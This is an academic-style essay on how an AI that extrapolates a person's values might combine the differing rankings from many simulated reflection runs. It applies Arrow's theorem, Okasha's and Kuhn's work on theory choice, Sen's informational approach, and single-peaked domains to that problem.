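Having too many acceptable rules is a less serious problem for science than for an extrapolating AI. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Kuhn thought disagreement useful because it spreads risk. Different scientists can develop different theories until one of them proves more successful. An AI has less room to spread risk this way. It can divide some of its resources between projects, but it cannot fill the same region with both people and untouched wilderness, or try out several futures of the whole world and keep the best. If several acceptable rules favour different futures, the choice of rule may again decide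 which future we get.

### Smaller escapes

Okasha considers some simpler ways out before turning to Sen. One applies when only two theories compete, because Arrow's theorem requires at least three options and majority rule meets all four conditions when there are two. Most of Kuhn's own examples are of this kind, such as oxygen against phlogiston. But climate scientists compare many models, and even a simple correlation between x and y has three standard explanations: x causes y, y causes x, or something else causes both. A statistician who estimates a quantity between 0 and 1 has infinitely many options. An AI that compares futures also has many options.

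Another idea is to look for the best theory without ranking the rest, as scientists often talk of accepting one theory. Okasha replies that similar impossibility results arise if the choices from different sets of theories must be consistent with each other in reasonable ways.

He gives more attention to the possibility that one criterion should be a dictator. A strong empiricist might say that fit with the data always comes first. Ernan McMullin, another philosopher of science, had argued that accuracy is valuable in itself while the other criteria are valuable only as signs of accuracy. Under such a dictatorship, the other criteria could still break ties. Simplicity could decide between theories that fit the data equally well, scope between those that were also equally simple, and so on. Okasha calls this a serial dictatorship, and it meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators.

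Okasha has two objections. With more than two criteria, someone must decide the order in which they break ties, and it is unclear whether simplicity should come before scope. His more important objection is that real data contain noise, such as errors of measurement. Suppose a straight line describes the true relation between two quantities, but the measurements scatter around it. A complicated curve can pass closer to the measured points than the line does by following the errors as well as the relation, but it will then tend to predict new measurements less accurately. Statisticians call this overfitting. So even someone who cares only about accurate prediction should sometimes prefer a simpler theory to one that fits the existing data better.

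This is a strong reply to the empiricist because it does not require valuing simplicity for its own sake. It does require an aim beyond the data, such as predicting new measurements, because without one there would be no reason to regard part of the data as noise.

### What critics made of the analogy

Okasha's paper started a research programme that has concentrated on finding ways to avoid the impossibility result, as Cosstick (2021) observes in *Helpful Scientific Rationality*. Some philosophers accept that criteria can take the place of voters but dispute one of Arrow's conditions. Rizza (2014), for example, argues in *Arrow’s theorem and theory choice* that theory choice rules ought to violate independence. A ranking of three theories is a sequence, and independence forces the rule to break it into three separate comparisons. Rizza thinks it inconsistent to adopt criteria for choosing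 a theory and then ignore part of the information they provide.

In the example above, two of the three criteria favour T₁ over T₂, two favour T₂ over T₃, and two favour T₃ over T₁. Three incoherent criteria would give the same counts if two of them placed T₁ above T₂, T₂ above T₃ and T₃ above T₁, and the third reversed all of these comparisons. A rule that uses only the number of criteria on each side of each pair discards the information that distinguishes coherent rankings from incoherent ones, so it is not surprising that its own output can be incoherent.

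Rizza would let the comparison of two theories depend also on how many others lie between them in each ranking. The Borda count does this and meets the remaining conditions. This answers the charge that no acceptable rule exists, though Rizza admits that it leaves Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules. His argument also assumes that the number of theories in between is informative. It may be, but that number can grow merely because someone adds a trivial variant of a theory to the list.

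Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, instead questions the standard of rationality, arguing that a more nuanced view of what scientific rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. For example, rationality might rule out some theories without ranking the rest. That may be enough for a scientist who can keep working on several theories, but it is less likely to be enough for an AI that has to act.

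Kuhn's remarks about vagueness suggest a further reply, which Okasha's method of splitting criteria leaves out. Two scientists may understand simplicity differently, and neither need accept that both senses count. A scientist whose criteria produce a circle could then reinterpret one of them. In the example, swapping T₁ and T₂ in the accuracy ranking removes the circle and puts T₂ first, while swapping T₂ and T₃ instead removes it and puts T₃ first. A small reinterpretation is therefore enough to give a result, and the scientist's choice of reinterpretation determines which one. In science, that fits Kuhn's view that personal judgment is a legitimate part of theory choice. Programmers who adjusted the definition of extrapolation until the circle disappeared would be making the same kind of choice about everyone's future.

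### From criteria to runs

Some of Okasha's argument applies directly to runs. He uses the example of scientific theories to show that rankings can pose Arrow's problem even if nobody holds them as preferences, and that Arrow's conditions can be supported for reasons unrelated to fairness. This matters most when all the runs start from one person, because fairness between people is then not at stake, but that alone does not remove Arrow's problem.

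However, a ranking by simplicity compares theories in only one respect, whereas an endpoint ranking is already an overall verdict. The person in run 1 has weighed total welfare against crowding and wild nature, and so has the person in run 2, with a different result. In this respect a run is more like one of Kuhn's scientists, who has already weighed the criteria, than like a criterion. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* makes a related point about Okasha's framework, which represents the criteria but not the scientists who have different preferences among them.

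*Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem 2026) separates the question of how one scientist should choose between theories from the question of how to combine a community's evaluations. Value extrapolation has the same two levels. Within each run, the person has to combine several values into an endpoint ranking, and Okasha's argument applies there too if those values only rank the futures. The AI then has to combine the endpoint rankings. Assuming that every run ends in a complete and transitive ranking means assuming that the first problem has a solution, perhaps because the person can judge how much better one future is than another in some respect. The ranking does not preserve those judgments, so the AI cannot use them when it combines the rankings unless the program also records them.

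The difference in kind also affects weights. Accuracy may deserve more weight than fruitfulness, and Kuhn's scientists disagree about this. Runs of one person provide no such reason for unequal weights, unless some runs are more reliable than others. Arrow's theorem does not assume equal weights, so weighting criteria unequally does not avoid its result. But the interchangeability of runs supports requiring anonymity, which would be strange to require of criteria.

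Anonymity removes disagreement over weights, but more than one rule satisfies it, so Kuhn's problem remains even when all voters have equal standing. For the 60 rankings in Grossi's example, the Kemeny rule orders the futures B, C, A. The Borda count gives B 69 points, A 58 and C 53, for an order of B, A, C. Both rules treat every run alike, but Kemeny ranks A worst and Borda ranks C worst.

Adding criteria also differs from adding runs. When Okasha splits simplicity into two criteria, a rule that counts criteria equally gives simplicity twice the influence it had before, so the result depends on how finely someone divides the criteria. An extra run is another sample of where reflection can lead. If the program selects paths at random, the share of runs that reach each endpoint will stabilize as the number of runs grows. The programmers can still affect those shares by deciding which paths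 are eligible and how likely each is, but not merely by running the same random procedure more times.

Okasha's argument for weak Pareto also becomes weaker. He argues that nothing counts against a theory that is better in every relevant respect. This requires a complete list of respects, and Kuhn said that his five were not exhaustive. Any actual collection of runs is also only a sample, so even if 3,000 runs all rank B above A, an untried path might lead the person to rank A above B. The agreement is good evidence that most paths lead to ranking B higher, but there could still be an argument for A.

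### When every run belongs to one person

The ban on dictators is the condition that most needs re-examining. If the runs start from different people, a dictator is one person whose values govern everyone else's future, and Arrow's original objection applies in full. If all the runs start from Fred, the dictator is also Fred. Any future the dictator favours is one that Fred could come to favour after reflection, and the AI does not impose anyone else's values on him.

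A dictatorship of this kind is also less unusual than it sounds. If the program chooses each path of reflection at random and the rule always follows run 1, the result is the same as running the extrapolation only once. Anyone who proposes extrapolating a person's values without asking whether a second attempt would end differently has in effect proposed a dictatorship. Ordinary people also reflect only once, and they do not usually worry that most of their other possible selves would have disagreed with them.

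Another advantage of following one run is that a reflective Fred would hold the resulting ranking, whereas a combined ranking may match none of the endpoints. If one run ends with B, A, C and another with A, C, B, the Borda count gives A, B, C, which neither version of Fred accepts.

But Fred has only one life in which to reflect, while the AI has the results of all the other runs, which are the best available evidence about whether run 1 was typical. Suppose that 2,990 of 3,000 runs rank B above A and ten rank A above B. A rule that follows one randomly generated run has a 1 in 300 chance of ranking A above B. Ordinary decisions often carry larger risks, but a decision about the whole future may be impossible to reverse.

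Okasha's reply to the empiricist also applies here. Data contain measurement errors, and a run may contain accidents, such as which argument came first. A rule that copies one run copies its accidents, much as an overfitted curve follows the errors in the data. On the evidential reading, where endpoint rankings are evidence about which futures are better, this is a good reason to use all the runs.

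The reply is much weaker on the constitutive reading. If what is better for Fred is simply what he would prefer after idealized reflection, and reflection can properly end in several places, there may be no further truth that accidents of reflection could obscure. We could call one path noisy only if we had a reason to think it a worse way to reflect. Dictatorship by run 1 would then be arbitrary, but it would not misrepresent what is better for Fred.

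The arbitrariness matters more the further apart the endpoints are. If nearly all of Fred's runs rank the important futures alike, following any one of them will probably do little harm, but most other sensible rules would then give nearly the same answer. If the runs disagree as sharply as the three in the circle, a random seed would determine which of Fred's possible selves has his ranking used.

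## The view that more information removes the problem: Sen's framework

In the circle of three runs, run 1 ranks A first, B second and C last. The ranking does not show whether B is almost as good as A in run 1 or almost as bad as C, or whether more is at stake in run 1 than in run 2. Amartya Sen traced Arrow's impossibility to the lack of such information, and Okasha favoured Sen's solution for scientific theories.

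Arrow deliberately left out comparisons of different people's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for someone. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) recalls that Arrow followed the economists' consensus of the 1940s that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen argues that without such comparisons, little remains except voting rules, which are a poor way to settle who should have what.

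An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that someone who sees only people's preferences cannot tell a transfer to the poor from a transfer to the rich. Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a government considers moving some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences about the transfer would be the same.

Sen keeps Arrow's conditions but gives the aggregation rule more information than rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider this the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. However, it works only with certain kinds of information, and the most obvious kind, strength of preference within each run, is not enough.

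### From rankings to scores

Sen replaces each ranking with a score function. For run i, the function uᵢ gives every future x a real number uᵢ(x), and a higher number means a better future according to that run. A social welfare functional is a function F that maps each profile of score functions (u₁, u₂, …, uₙ) in its domain to one combined ranking. The scores need not measure welfare, despite the functional's name.

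Unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and the ban on dictators carry over, with higher scores in place of higher ranks. Independence becomes a condition on scores, called the independence of irrelevant utilities. If each run gives x the same score in two profiles, and also gives y the same score in both, then the combined order of x and y must be the same in both profiles.

Some differences between numbers reflect only the choice of scale. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is the same as one of 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so a sensible rule should not respond to the difference between 20 and 68. Sen handles this with invariance conditions. Each condition lists the changes to the scores that make no real difference and requires F to return the same ranking before and after any of them. The more changes a condition lists, the less information F can use. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes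 such conditions as making some information "inadmissible".

The list depends partly on the scale:

- **Ordinal:** only the order matters, so any change that preserves it makes no difference. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 could become 1,000, 2 and 1.
- **Cardinal:** the relative sizes of differences matter too. We may multiply a run's scores by a positive number and add any number, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. With scores of 10, 6 and 0, the second gap is one and a half times the first, and it remains so after any such change.
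- **Ratio:** zero has a fixed meaning, as it does for length, so we may only multiply by a positive number. One score can then be twice another.
- **Absolute:** the numbers themselves have meaning, as in a count of objects, so we may not change them at all.

It also depends on whether we may change each run's scores separately. If we may, a difference of 4 in run 1 need not mean as much as a difference of 4 in run 2. If the same change must apply to every run, comparisons between runs keep their meaning.

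### Why strength of preference is not enough

Okasha, following Sen, points out that Arrow's independence condition combines the independence of irrelevant utilities with ordinal non-comparability. The second requires that the combined ranking stay the same when we change each run's scores separately in any way that preserves their order.

The two together yield Arrow's condition. Suppose each run orders A and B the same way in two profiles. We can stretch or squeeze each run's scores in the first profile until its scores for A and B match those in the second. By ordinal non-comparability, this doesn't change the combined ranking. By the independence of irrelevant utilities, the combined order of A and B is then the same in both profiles. That order therefore depends only on how each run orders A and B.

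Sen avoids the impossibility by giving up ordinal non-comparability while retaining the independence of irrelevant utilities. Okasha describes this as abandoning the letter of Arrow's condition but keeping its spirit. A rule can still compare two futures without reference to a third, but it can now also use how good each future is according to each run.

Suppose we replace ordinal scores with cardinal ones but let each run keep its own arbitrary unit and zero. The same stretching argument works. Run 1's scores of 10 and 6 for A and B become 1 and 0 if we subtract 6 and divide by 4, and a similar change can turn any two unequal scores into any other two in the same order. Arrow's independence condition therefore follows again, and so does his theorem, as Sen proved in 1970. Roberts (2006) gives the intuition in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Within one run, the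 size of a difference is meaningful only relative to another difference. That comparison requires a third future, which independence doesn't allow us to consider.

The theorem by Kalai and Schmeidler that one writer cited against CEV also applies to strengths of preference that can't be compared between people. Muehlhauser hoped that neuroscience could measure how strongly people want things, but that would not be enough by itself, because the measurements would also have to be comparable between people.

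Numbers make the difficulty easier to see. The scores below produce the three rankings in the circle.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Run 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Sum if run 1's scores triple | 33 | 28 | 19 |

Adding the scores puts C first. If we triple run 1's scores to 30, 18 and 0, its ranking and the relative sizes of its gaps stay the same, but A now has the highest total and C the lowest. C comes first if the multiplier is below 1.5, B if it is between 1.5 and 1.75, and A if it is higher. So if nothing fixes the size of run 1's unit, whoever chooses it can make any of the three futures come first.

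Tripled numbers could also mean that everything came to matter three times as much to the person in run 1. An invariance condition makes the rule ignore such a real change along with harmless changes of unit. In *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Nebel (2023) notes that several theorists, including Nebel, question the step from non-comparability to invariance. If they are right, the formal result is less conclusive than it looks. But the AI would still have to find out whether a 30 from run 1 meant a stronger preference or a smaller unit.

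### What comparability makes possible

Suppose that all runs share a unit, though each may have its own zero. We can then say that moving from A to C loses more in run 1 (10) than it gains in run 2 (9). Under this assumption, ranking futures by the sum of their scores meets all of Arrow's conditions. Adding 5 to every score in run 1 adds 5 to every future's total, and changing the shared unit multiplies every total by the same number, so neither changes the order. Roberts reports that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only units are comparable, the only rules that meet the conditions are weighted sums of the runs' scores. Anonymity makes the weights equal. The result leaves the ranking open only where two totals tie.

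Suppose instead that levels are comparable, so we can say that C is worse in run 1 than A is in run 3, even if the sizes of differences mean nothing. Maximin then passes, because it ranks futures by their lowest score in any run, and applying the same order-preserving change to every run does not affect which lowest score is higher. In the example, every future has a lowest score of 0, so maximin ties all three. Its refinement, leximin, breaks ties by the next-lowest score, which is 3 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C, so it ranks C first, then B, then A.

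Maximin is a version of John Rawls's principle that institutions should be judged by how they treat the people who have least. That is a serious moral argument when the inputs are people's welfare. It loses much of its force when all the runs start from Fred, because a run that gives the chosen future a low score is not a person living in poverty. The rule also lets a single run determine how a future ranks. If 2,999 runs score B at 10 and one scores it at 0, maximin ranks B equal to a future that every run scores at 0. Someone might still defend maximin as caution, arguing that an AI should avoid any future that one of Fred's reflective selves would find terrible.

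Shared grades are another way to compare levels. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of median grading, each voter grades each option excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the rule ranks options by their middle grade. With an odd number of voters, three or more, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades. But the grades must mean the same to everyone. If one run's "good" may be another's "acceptable", the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

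The table sets out the main combinations. An entry such as "sum" names a rule that meets Arrow's conditions when they apply to scores.

| Scale | If each run's scores may change separately | If the runs share a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | No rule passes | Maximin, leximin, median |
| Cardinal | No rule passes | Sum, if only the unit is shared; sum, maximin and leximin, if the zero is shared too |
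| Ratio | Product, if no score is negative | All of the above, and sums of square roots if no score is negative |
| Absolute | Does not arise, since no change is possible | Any rule that meets the other conditions |

Comparisons between people's utilities need not be exact. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only full comparability and no comparability, and he worked out the cases in between. He later illustrated the idea with Nero, who may have enjoyed watching Rome burn. Hardly anyone doubts that the other Romans together lost more than Nero gained, even though nobody can put all their utilities on one exact scale.

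The same is true of the three runs. Suppose that runs 2 and 3 share a unit, and the programmers know only that run 1's unit is worth between 0.5 and 1.4 times as much as theirs. C has the highest sum throughout that range, so the AI can choose C without knowing the exact figure. If the range is instead 1 to 3, each of the three futures comes first somewhere in it, so this rough knowledge does not settle the choice.

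### A fixed zero instead of a shared unit

An escape is also possible if each run has its own unit but zero has the same meaning in all of them. Percentage changes are then comparable, as Okasha notes, because a rise from 4 to 6 is a rise of 50 per cent in any unit. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, identified all the continuous rules that this information permits. A rule is continuous if a clear preference between two futures survives sufficiently small changes in their scores. When no score is negative, these rules raise each run's score to a power, which serves as that run's weight, and multiply the results. With equal weights, they rank futures by the product of their scores.

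Ranking by products does not depend on the size of the unit. If we replace the zeros in the example with ones, the products are 30 for A, 60 for B and 90 for C. Tripling run 1's scores triples all three products, so C still comes first.

Products do depend heavily on where zero lies. With the original scores, every future has a zero in some run, so all three products are zero and the rule returns a tie. Raising B's score in run 1 from 6 to 9 would not help B. Even with ones replacing the zeros, subtracting 0.9 from each of run 1's scores changes the products to 27.3, 51 and 9, so B moves into first place and C falls to last. Anyone using this rule therefore needs a good reason for putting zero where it is.

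A natural zero for futures might be a world with nothing that matters, good or bad. But a run might rank a future full of suffering below an empty one and so give it a negative score. The product of two negative scores is positive, so the plain product would no longer give a sensible ranking. Weymark and Tsui showed that if scores may be negative, a continuous rule that meets weak Pareto under separate ratio scales must be a dictatorship.

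Nebel gives a shorter proof, and its first step explains much of the result. Compare a future that scores 2 in run 1 and −2 in run 2 with a neutral future that scores 0 in both. We may multiply either run's scores by any positive number. This can turn 2 into 2,000 or −2 into −0.002, but it leaves the zeros unchanged, so the verdict cannot depend on the size of the positive or negative score. The verdict also cannot be a tie, because then every future with a positive score in run 1 and a negative one in run 2 would tie with the neutral future, and hence with every other such future. Scores of 3 and −1 would tie with scores of 2 and −2, although the former are higher in both runs. So one run's ranking has to override the other's, however small the difference between its own scores for the two futures.

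For continuous rules, separate ratio scales avoid the impossibility only if scores are non-negative. Okasha states this without limiting it to continuous rules, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a discontinuous head-count rule that meets Arrow's conditions even with negative scores. It ranks futures by how many runs give them a negative score, with the fewest first, and uses one fixed run to break ties. The rule is crude because it treats a score of −1 like one of −1,000, and if no run gives any future a negative score, the tie-breaking run decides the whole ranking.

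### Two scientific rules that use scores

Okasha shows that scientists already use rules of the kind Sen had in mind. In Bayesian inference, each theory has a prior probability, which measures how plausible it was before the evidence came in, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. The rule ranks theories by the product of the two. In the invented example below, the prior and the likelihood rank the theories in opposite orders.

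| | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

T₂ comes first. If the prior probabilities were 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, both criteria would rank the theories as before, but the products would be 0.08, 0.045 and 0.025, and T₁ would come first. The Bayesian rule can distinguish these two cases, which a rule limited to rankings could not do, and it satisfies weak Pareto, the ban on dictators and the independence of irrelevant utilities.

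The rule does not accept every profile, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the prior probabilities of rival theories cannot add up to more than 1. Okasha proves that this restriction does not explain how the rule escapes Arrow's result. We can rescale any scores to fit these limits without changing their order, so a rule that used only the order would still face Arrow's problem.

His other example is statistical model selection, which chooses between possible curves for noisy data. Under the Akaike criterion, a hypothesis's score is the logarithm of its likelihood minus the number of adjustable parameters in its family. A straight line has two such parameters and a parabola three. If the best line has a log-likelihood of −20 and the best parabola −19.5, their scores are −22 and −22.5, so the line wins. If the parabola's log-likelihood were −17, it would score −20 and win. The parabola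 fits better and the line is simpler in both cases, so the choice depends on how much better the parabola fits.

Okasha treats the numbers in both examples as absolute, which automatically makes them comparable in Sen's formal sense. He adds that a comparison can be meaningful in this sense even if nobody would have any reason to make it. For example, if a program prints a fixed number for every future in every run, "6 in run 1 is less than 9 in run 2" is a true statement about the numbers, but it does not imply that the person in run 2 thinks C better than the person in run 1 thinks B. The Bayesian and Akaike rules are persuasive because statisticians have separate arguments for combining those numbers in those ways.

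### How often the information exists

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, Stegenga (2015) replied that such information is rare in science. Counting parameters measures simplicity only when the theories are models of data. In the 1940s, biologists debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither theory had parameters to count. Okasha himself thinks fruitfulness may allow only a ranking. Even measuring accuracy depends on a convention, since statisticians usually add the squares of a model's errors but could add the fourth powers.

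Stegenga also asks what happens to Kuhn's criteria in the Bayesian example. If simplicity, scope and fruitfulness help determine a theory's prior probability, some rule must combine them into that probability, and Arrow's problem arises for that rule. If probabilities replace the criteria, the example no longer concerns the problem Okasha set out to solve.

In his 2015 reply, Okasha sees little real disagreement about how common the information is. He had claimed only that the escape is open in some cases, and he agrees that it is closed in others. He meant the Bayesian example to illustrate choice by several conflicting criteria, not Kuhn's five in particular. He does correct Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale to be comparable, since separate ratio scales with non-negative scores are enough. He also corrects Stegenga's account of comparability, on which one person who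 doubles her utilities obliges the other to double hers, because the condition constrains the rule rather than the people.

Okasha's technical argument is stronger, but Stegenga's worry about where the numbers come from remains, and it also applies to runs. If a person's values only rank the futures, the run produces no scores. Some people may have only a ranking after reflection, because they cannot say how much one value matters against another or because they reject the question. In run 3, the person values wild nature above everything. If that means no gain in population could make up for any loss of wilderness, then scores of 10, 3 and 0 misrepresent the person's values, because they give the loss of wilderness a finite size that other gains could outweigh.

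Runs have an advantage over Kuhn's criteria here, because every run produces an overall evaluation of how good a future is. A program can also give every run the same questions in the same format. This makes mixed scales less likely, but a unit may still mean different things in two runs whose values differ.

### Too many rules again

Even if the scores are comparable, the choice of rule can change the ranking. It hardly matters for the original scores in the example. From highest to lowest, C has scores of 10, 9 and 0, B has 10, 6 and 0, and A has 10, 3 and 0. Any rule that treats runs alike and responds to every increase in a score must therefore rank them C, B, A. But if run 1's correct scores are the tripled ones, the rules disagree. The sum puts A first. Leximin puts B first, and so does adding the square roots of the scores, which gives extra weight to gains at the low end.

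More information therefore brings back Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules, as Okasha concedes. Further conditions can rule some of them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1978 result by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers, who assumed that both units and levels are comparable but that zero has no fixed meaning. They added anonymity, a stronger version of Pareto, a mild equity requirement, and a requirement to ignore runs that are indifferent between all the options. This leaves only leximin and rules that rank options by their sum, except perhaps in ties.

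This list may be short because the assumptions are too restrictive. Roberts points out that they prevent a rule from becoming more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If a rule counts scores of (10, 10) as exactly as good as (8, 14), it must also count them as exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), since changes of unit and zero turn one comparison into the others. Someone who finds this too rigid will want the scores to carry more information, which will allow more rules to pass.

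Bayesians avoid the problem of too many rules because they have a reason to multiply. By the laws of probability, the product of prior and likelihood is proportional to the probability of the theory given the evidence. For runs, a reason to choose one rule over another would have to come from what the scores are for. If they represent different people's stakes in the future, the choice between the sum and leximin is partly a question about fairness. If they are fallible estimates of how good each future is, the choice depends on what kind of errors they contain. When errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, averaging is a good way to estimate the true value, and the average of the tripled scores puts A first. When a few runs may be wildly wrong, the median is safer, and it puts B first because run 1's score of 30 for A no longer counts for more than any other score above the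 middle.

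## The view that endpoint rankings share a structure: convergence and single-peakedness

Sen's escape gives the rule more information about each run. Another escape keeps plain rankings but requires the rule to handle fewer profiles. Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires the rule to handle every logically possible profile, including the circle in which three runs rank the futures A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Pairwise majority fails on that circle, but this would hardly matter if idealized reflection could never produce one.

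How far this helps depends on how much the endpoint rankings have in common. They might be identical, which would leave no disagreement to resolve, or they might differ only in ways that never produce majority cycles, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Would fully rational people agree?

The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people, by definition, converge completely in what they want. On his account, which Adler examines, fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and have desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Those desires must also have a justification "that other people also could see to be a justification".

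Adler calls the corresponding condition Ordering Convergence, which allows only profiles in which every advisor has the same ranking. If that ranking is complete, the combined ranking copies it. Every run then counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense, but harmlessly, since no run overrules another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about Zelig, who takes on the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour outvote the third member whenever that member disagrees, so Zelig is technically a dictator even though he only follows. When few profiles are possible, the ban on dictators can therefore exclude harmless rules.

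To test Smith's argument, Adler imagines two advisors who have the same full information, know each other's preferences, and know that both are rational in Smith's sense. If their rankings differ, the first advisor has to admit that the second disagrees despite knowing as much and reasoning as well. The first advisor then cannot regard their own ranking as justifiable to the second.

Adler accepts this reasoning only if a justification may not refer to who holds the values in question. Suppose one person prefers Renaissance painting and another prefers modern painting, and each explains that this fits the aesthetic values they have had since childhood. They can understand each other completely and still disagree. Requiring impartiality does not remove the difficulty. In Adler's example, Sarah sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher income taxes, even at substantial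 cost to overall well-being. Her reason is that equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held.

The dispute is therefore about what rationality requires. In a tradition that runs from David Hume to modern economics, people are rational if their preferences fit together, for example by being transitive. On this view, someone who wants to eat a saucer of mud can be rational. Smith could reply that rationality may involve more than people realize when they use the word, just as water was H₂O before anyone knew it. Adler concludes that one can reasonably accept or reject Ordering Convergence.

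Smith also suggests that if rational argument could not bring people's desires together, there would be no moral facts. Anyone who believes in moral facts would then have to believe in convergence. Adler sees no good reason to accept this. Many people see widespread moral disagreement and still assert moral truths, and some aggregation rules yield at least some facts about what is better even when advisors disagree.

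A definition of rationality would not help an AI much in any case. If two runs end in different rankings, Smith's definition implies that at least one fell short of full rationality but does not identify which, so the AI still has two rankings. Knowing that a particular extrapolation procedure tends to bring runs together would be more useful. Adler's version of the argument suggests that runs might converge if the simulated people knew one another's conclusions, as his advisors do. If a simulated person never learns where the other runs ended, nothing prompts them to ask whether their ranking can be justified to someone who disagrees. People who had matured together, as Yudkowsky proposed, would have to ask that question.

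Adler's examples of disagreement are also less persuasive when all the runs start from one person. The two art lovers appeal to different childhoods, whereas all of Fred's runs share one. This makes convergence more likely than it is between strangers but doesn't guarantee it, since Horne's Greenie could become either a conservationist or an eco-terrorist from the same starting desires.

### What "possible" means

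If runs need not agree, we have to decide which profiles a rule must accept. Adler notes that social choice theorists have studied restricted domains at length but have said little about the sense in which a profile has to be possible. He gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Without a proof or a counterexample, someone can reasonably believe the conjecture or its negation. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so one of the two is impossible.

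Adler thinks this stricter kind of possibility should determine the domain. A profile belongs to the domain only if, in some possible world, the advisors are rational, well informed and impartial and have those rankings. The designers' ignorance, which mattered on Arrow's rationale, does not enlarge this domain.

Programmers are in Arrow's position, because their program needs instructions for every profile they cannot rule out. But they can still benefit if Adler's domain turns out to be small. Suppose their rule follows the majorities whenever these form a ranking and uses the Borda count otherwise. The programmers do not have to know whether circles are possible. If circles are impossible, the Borda count is never used, and the rule meets Arrow's remaining conditions on every profile that can occur, barring a Zelig. Otherwise, the rule violates independence but still gives the AI a ranking.

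### Futures on a line

A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that every run ranks options lower the further they are from its top option in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses tax rates as an example. A libertarian's favourite rate is lower than a socialist's, but each may like other rates less the further they are from their own favourite.

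The circle is not single-peaked on any line. One of the three futures must be in the middle, and a single-peaked run cannot rank the middle future last. In the circle, every future is last in some run, so none can go in the middle.

Now suppose that in run 3 the person instead comes to think that a smaller population is always better because it puts less pressure on wild nature, and ranks the futures C, B, A. The other two runs stay the same.

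| Contest | Run 1 prefers | Run 2 prefers | Run 3 prefers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | B | B, by 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

The majorities now form the ranking B, C, A. The profile is single-peaked when the options are ordered A, B, C, from the largest population to the smallest. Run 1's favourite is at one end of this order, run 3's is at the other, and run 2's is in the middle.

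The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of runs is odd and the profile is single-peaked, pairwise majority always yields a ranking, and the median favourite comes first. To find the median favourite, we list the runs' favourites in their order along the line and take the middle one.

The median favourite, M, beats any future to its right because more than half of the runs have their favourite at M or to its left. All of these runs prefer M, since the other future is further from their favourite in the same direction. The same argument works for futures to the left, so M beats every other future.

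We can find the rest of the ranking by deleting M from every run's list. The rankings of the remaining futures are still single-peaked on the shortened line, so the new median favourite beats all the others and takes second place. We repeat this until no futures are left. In the example, deleting B leaves A as the favourite in run 1 and C as the favourite in runs 2 and 3, so C comes second and A last.

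Nobody has to know the line in advance, since pairwise majority does not use it, and different profiles may have different lines. Pairwise majority always satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and it has no dictator if the possible profiles are varied enough that every run is sometimes away from the median. On such a domain, it therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

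With an even number of runs, ties can make the majority ranking intransitive. Suppose there are only two runs, with the rankings C, A, B and B, C, A, which are single-peaked on the line from B through C to A. Majority rule ties A with B and B with C. Transitivity would then require a tie between A and C, but both runs rank C above A. One remedy, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980, is to add a "phantom" voter whose fixed ranking makes the total odd. In an extrapolation, the programmers would have to choose the phantom's ranking, which would give them a casting vote. A simpler remedy, which no election offers, is to carry out one more run.

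The median is also useful if some runs go badly wrong, because a few bizarre endpoints have little effect on it. If a run's favourite is already to the right of the median, moving it to the far right doesn't change the top option in the combined ranking.

### A weaker condition that is still enough

Single-peakedness is stricter than necessary for majorities to form a ranking. Sen showed in 1966 that it is a special case of value restriction, which requires that any three futures include one that no run ranks first, one that no run ranks second, or one that no run ranks last. Single-peaked profiles meet this condition because the future that lies between the other two on the shared axis is never ranked last. With an odd number of runs and no ties, value restriction guarantees that the majorities form a ranking.

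Suppose the three runs end in A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, C, A. Every future is last in one of them, so the profile is not single-peaked. But no run puts A in the middle, and the majorities give the ranking A, B, C. This could happen if one question always matters most to the person, such as whether a very large population is good, and only A has such a population. A would then always come first or last, depending on how reflection settled the question.

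If three runs each rank three futures without ties, there are 216 possible profiles. Of these, 168 are single-peaked and 204 satisfy value restriction. The 12 that violate value restriction are exactly the ones that produce a majority cycle.

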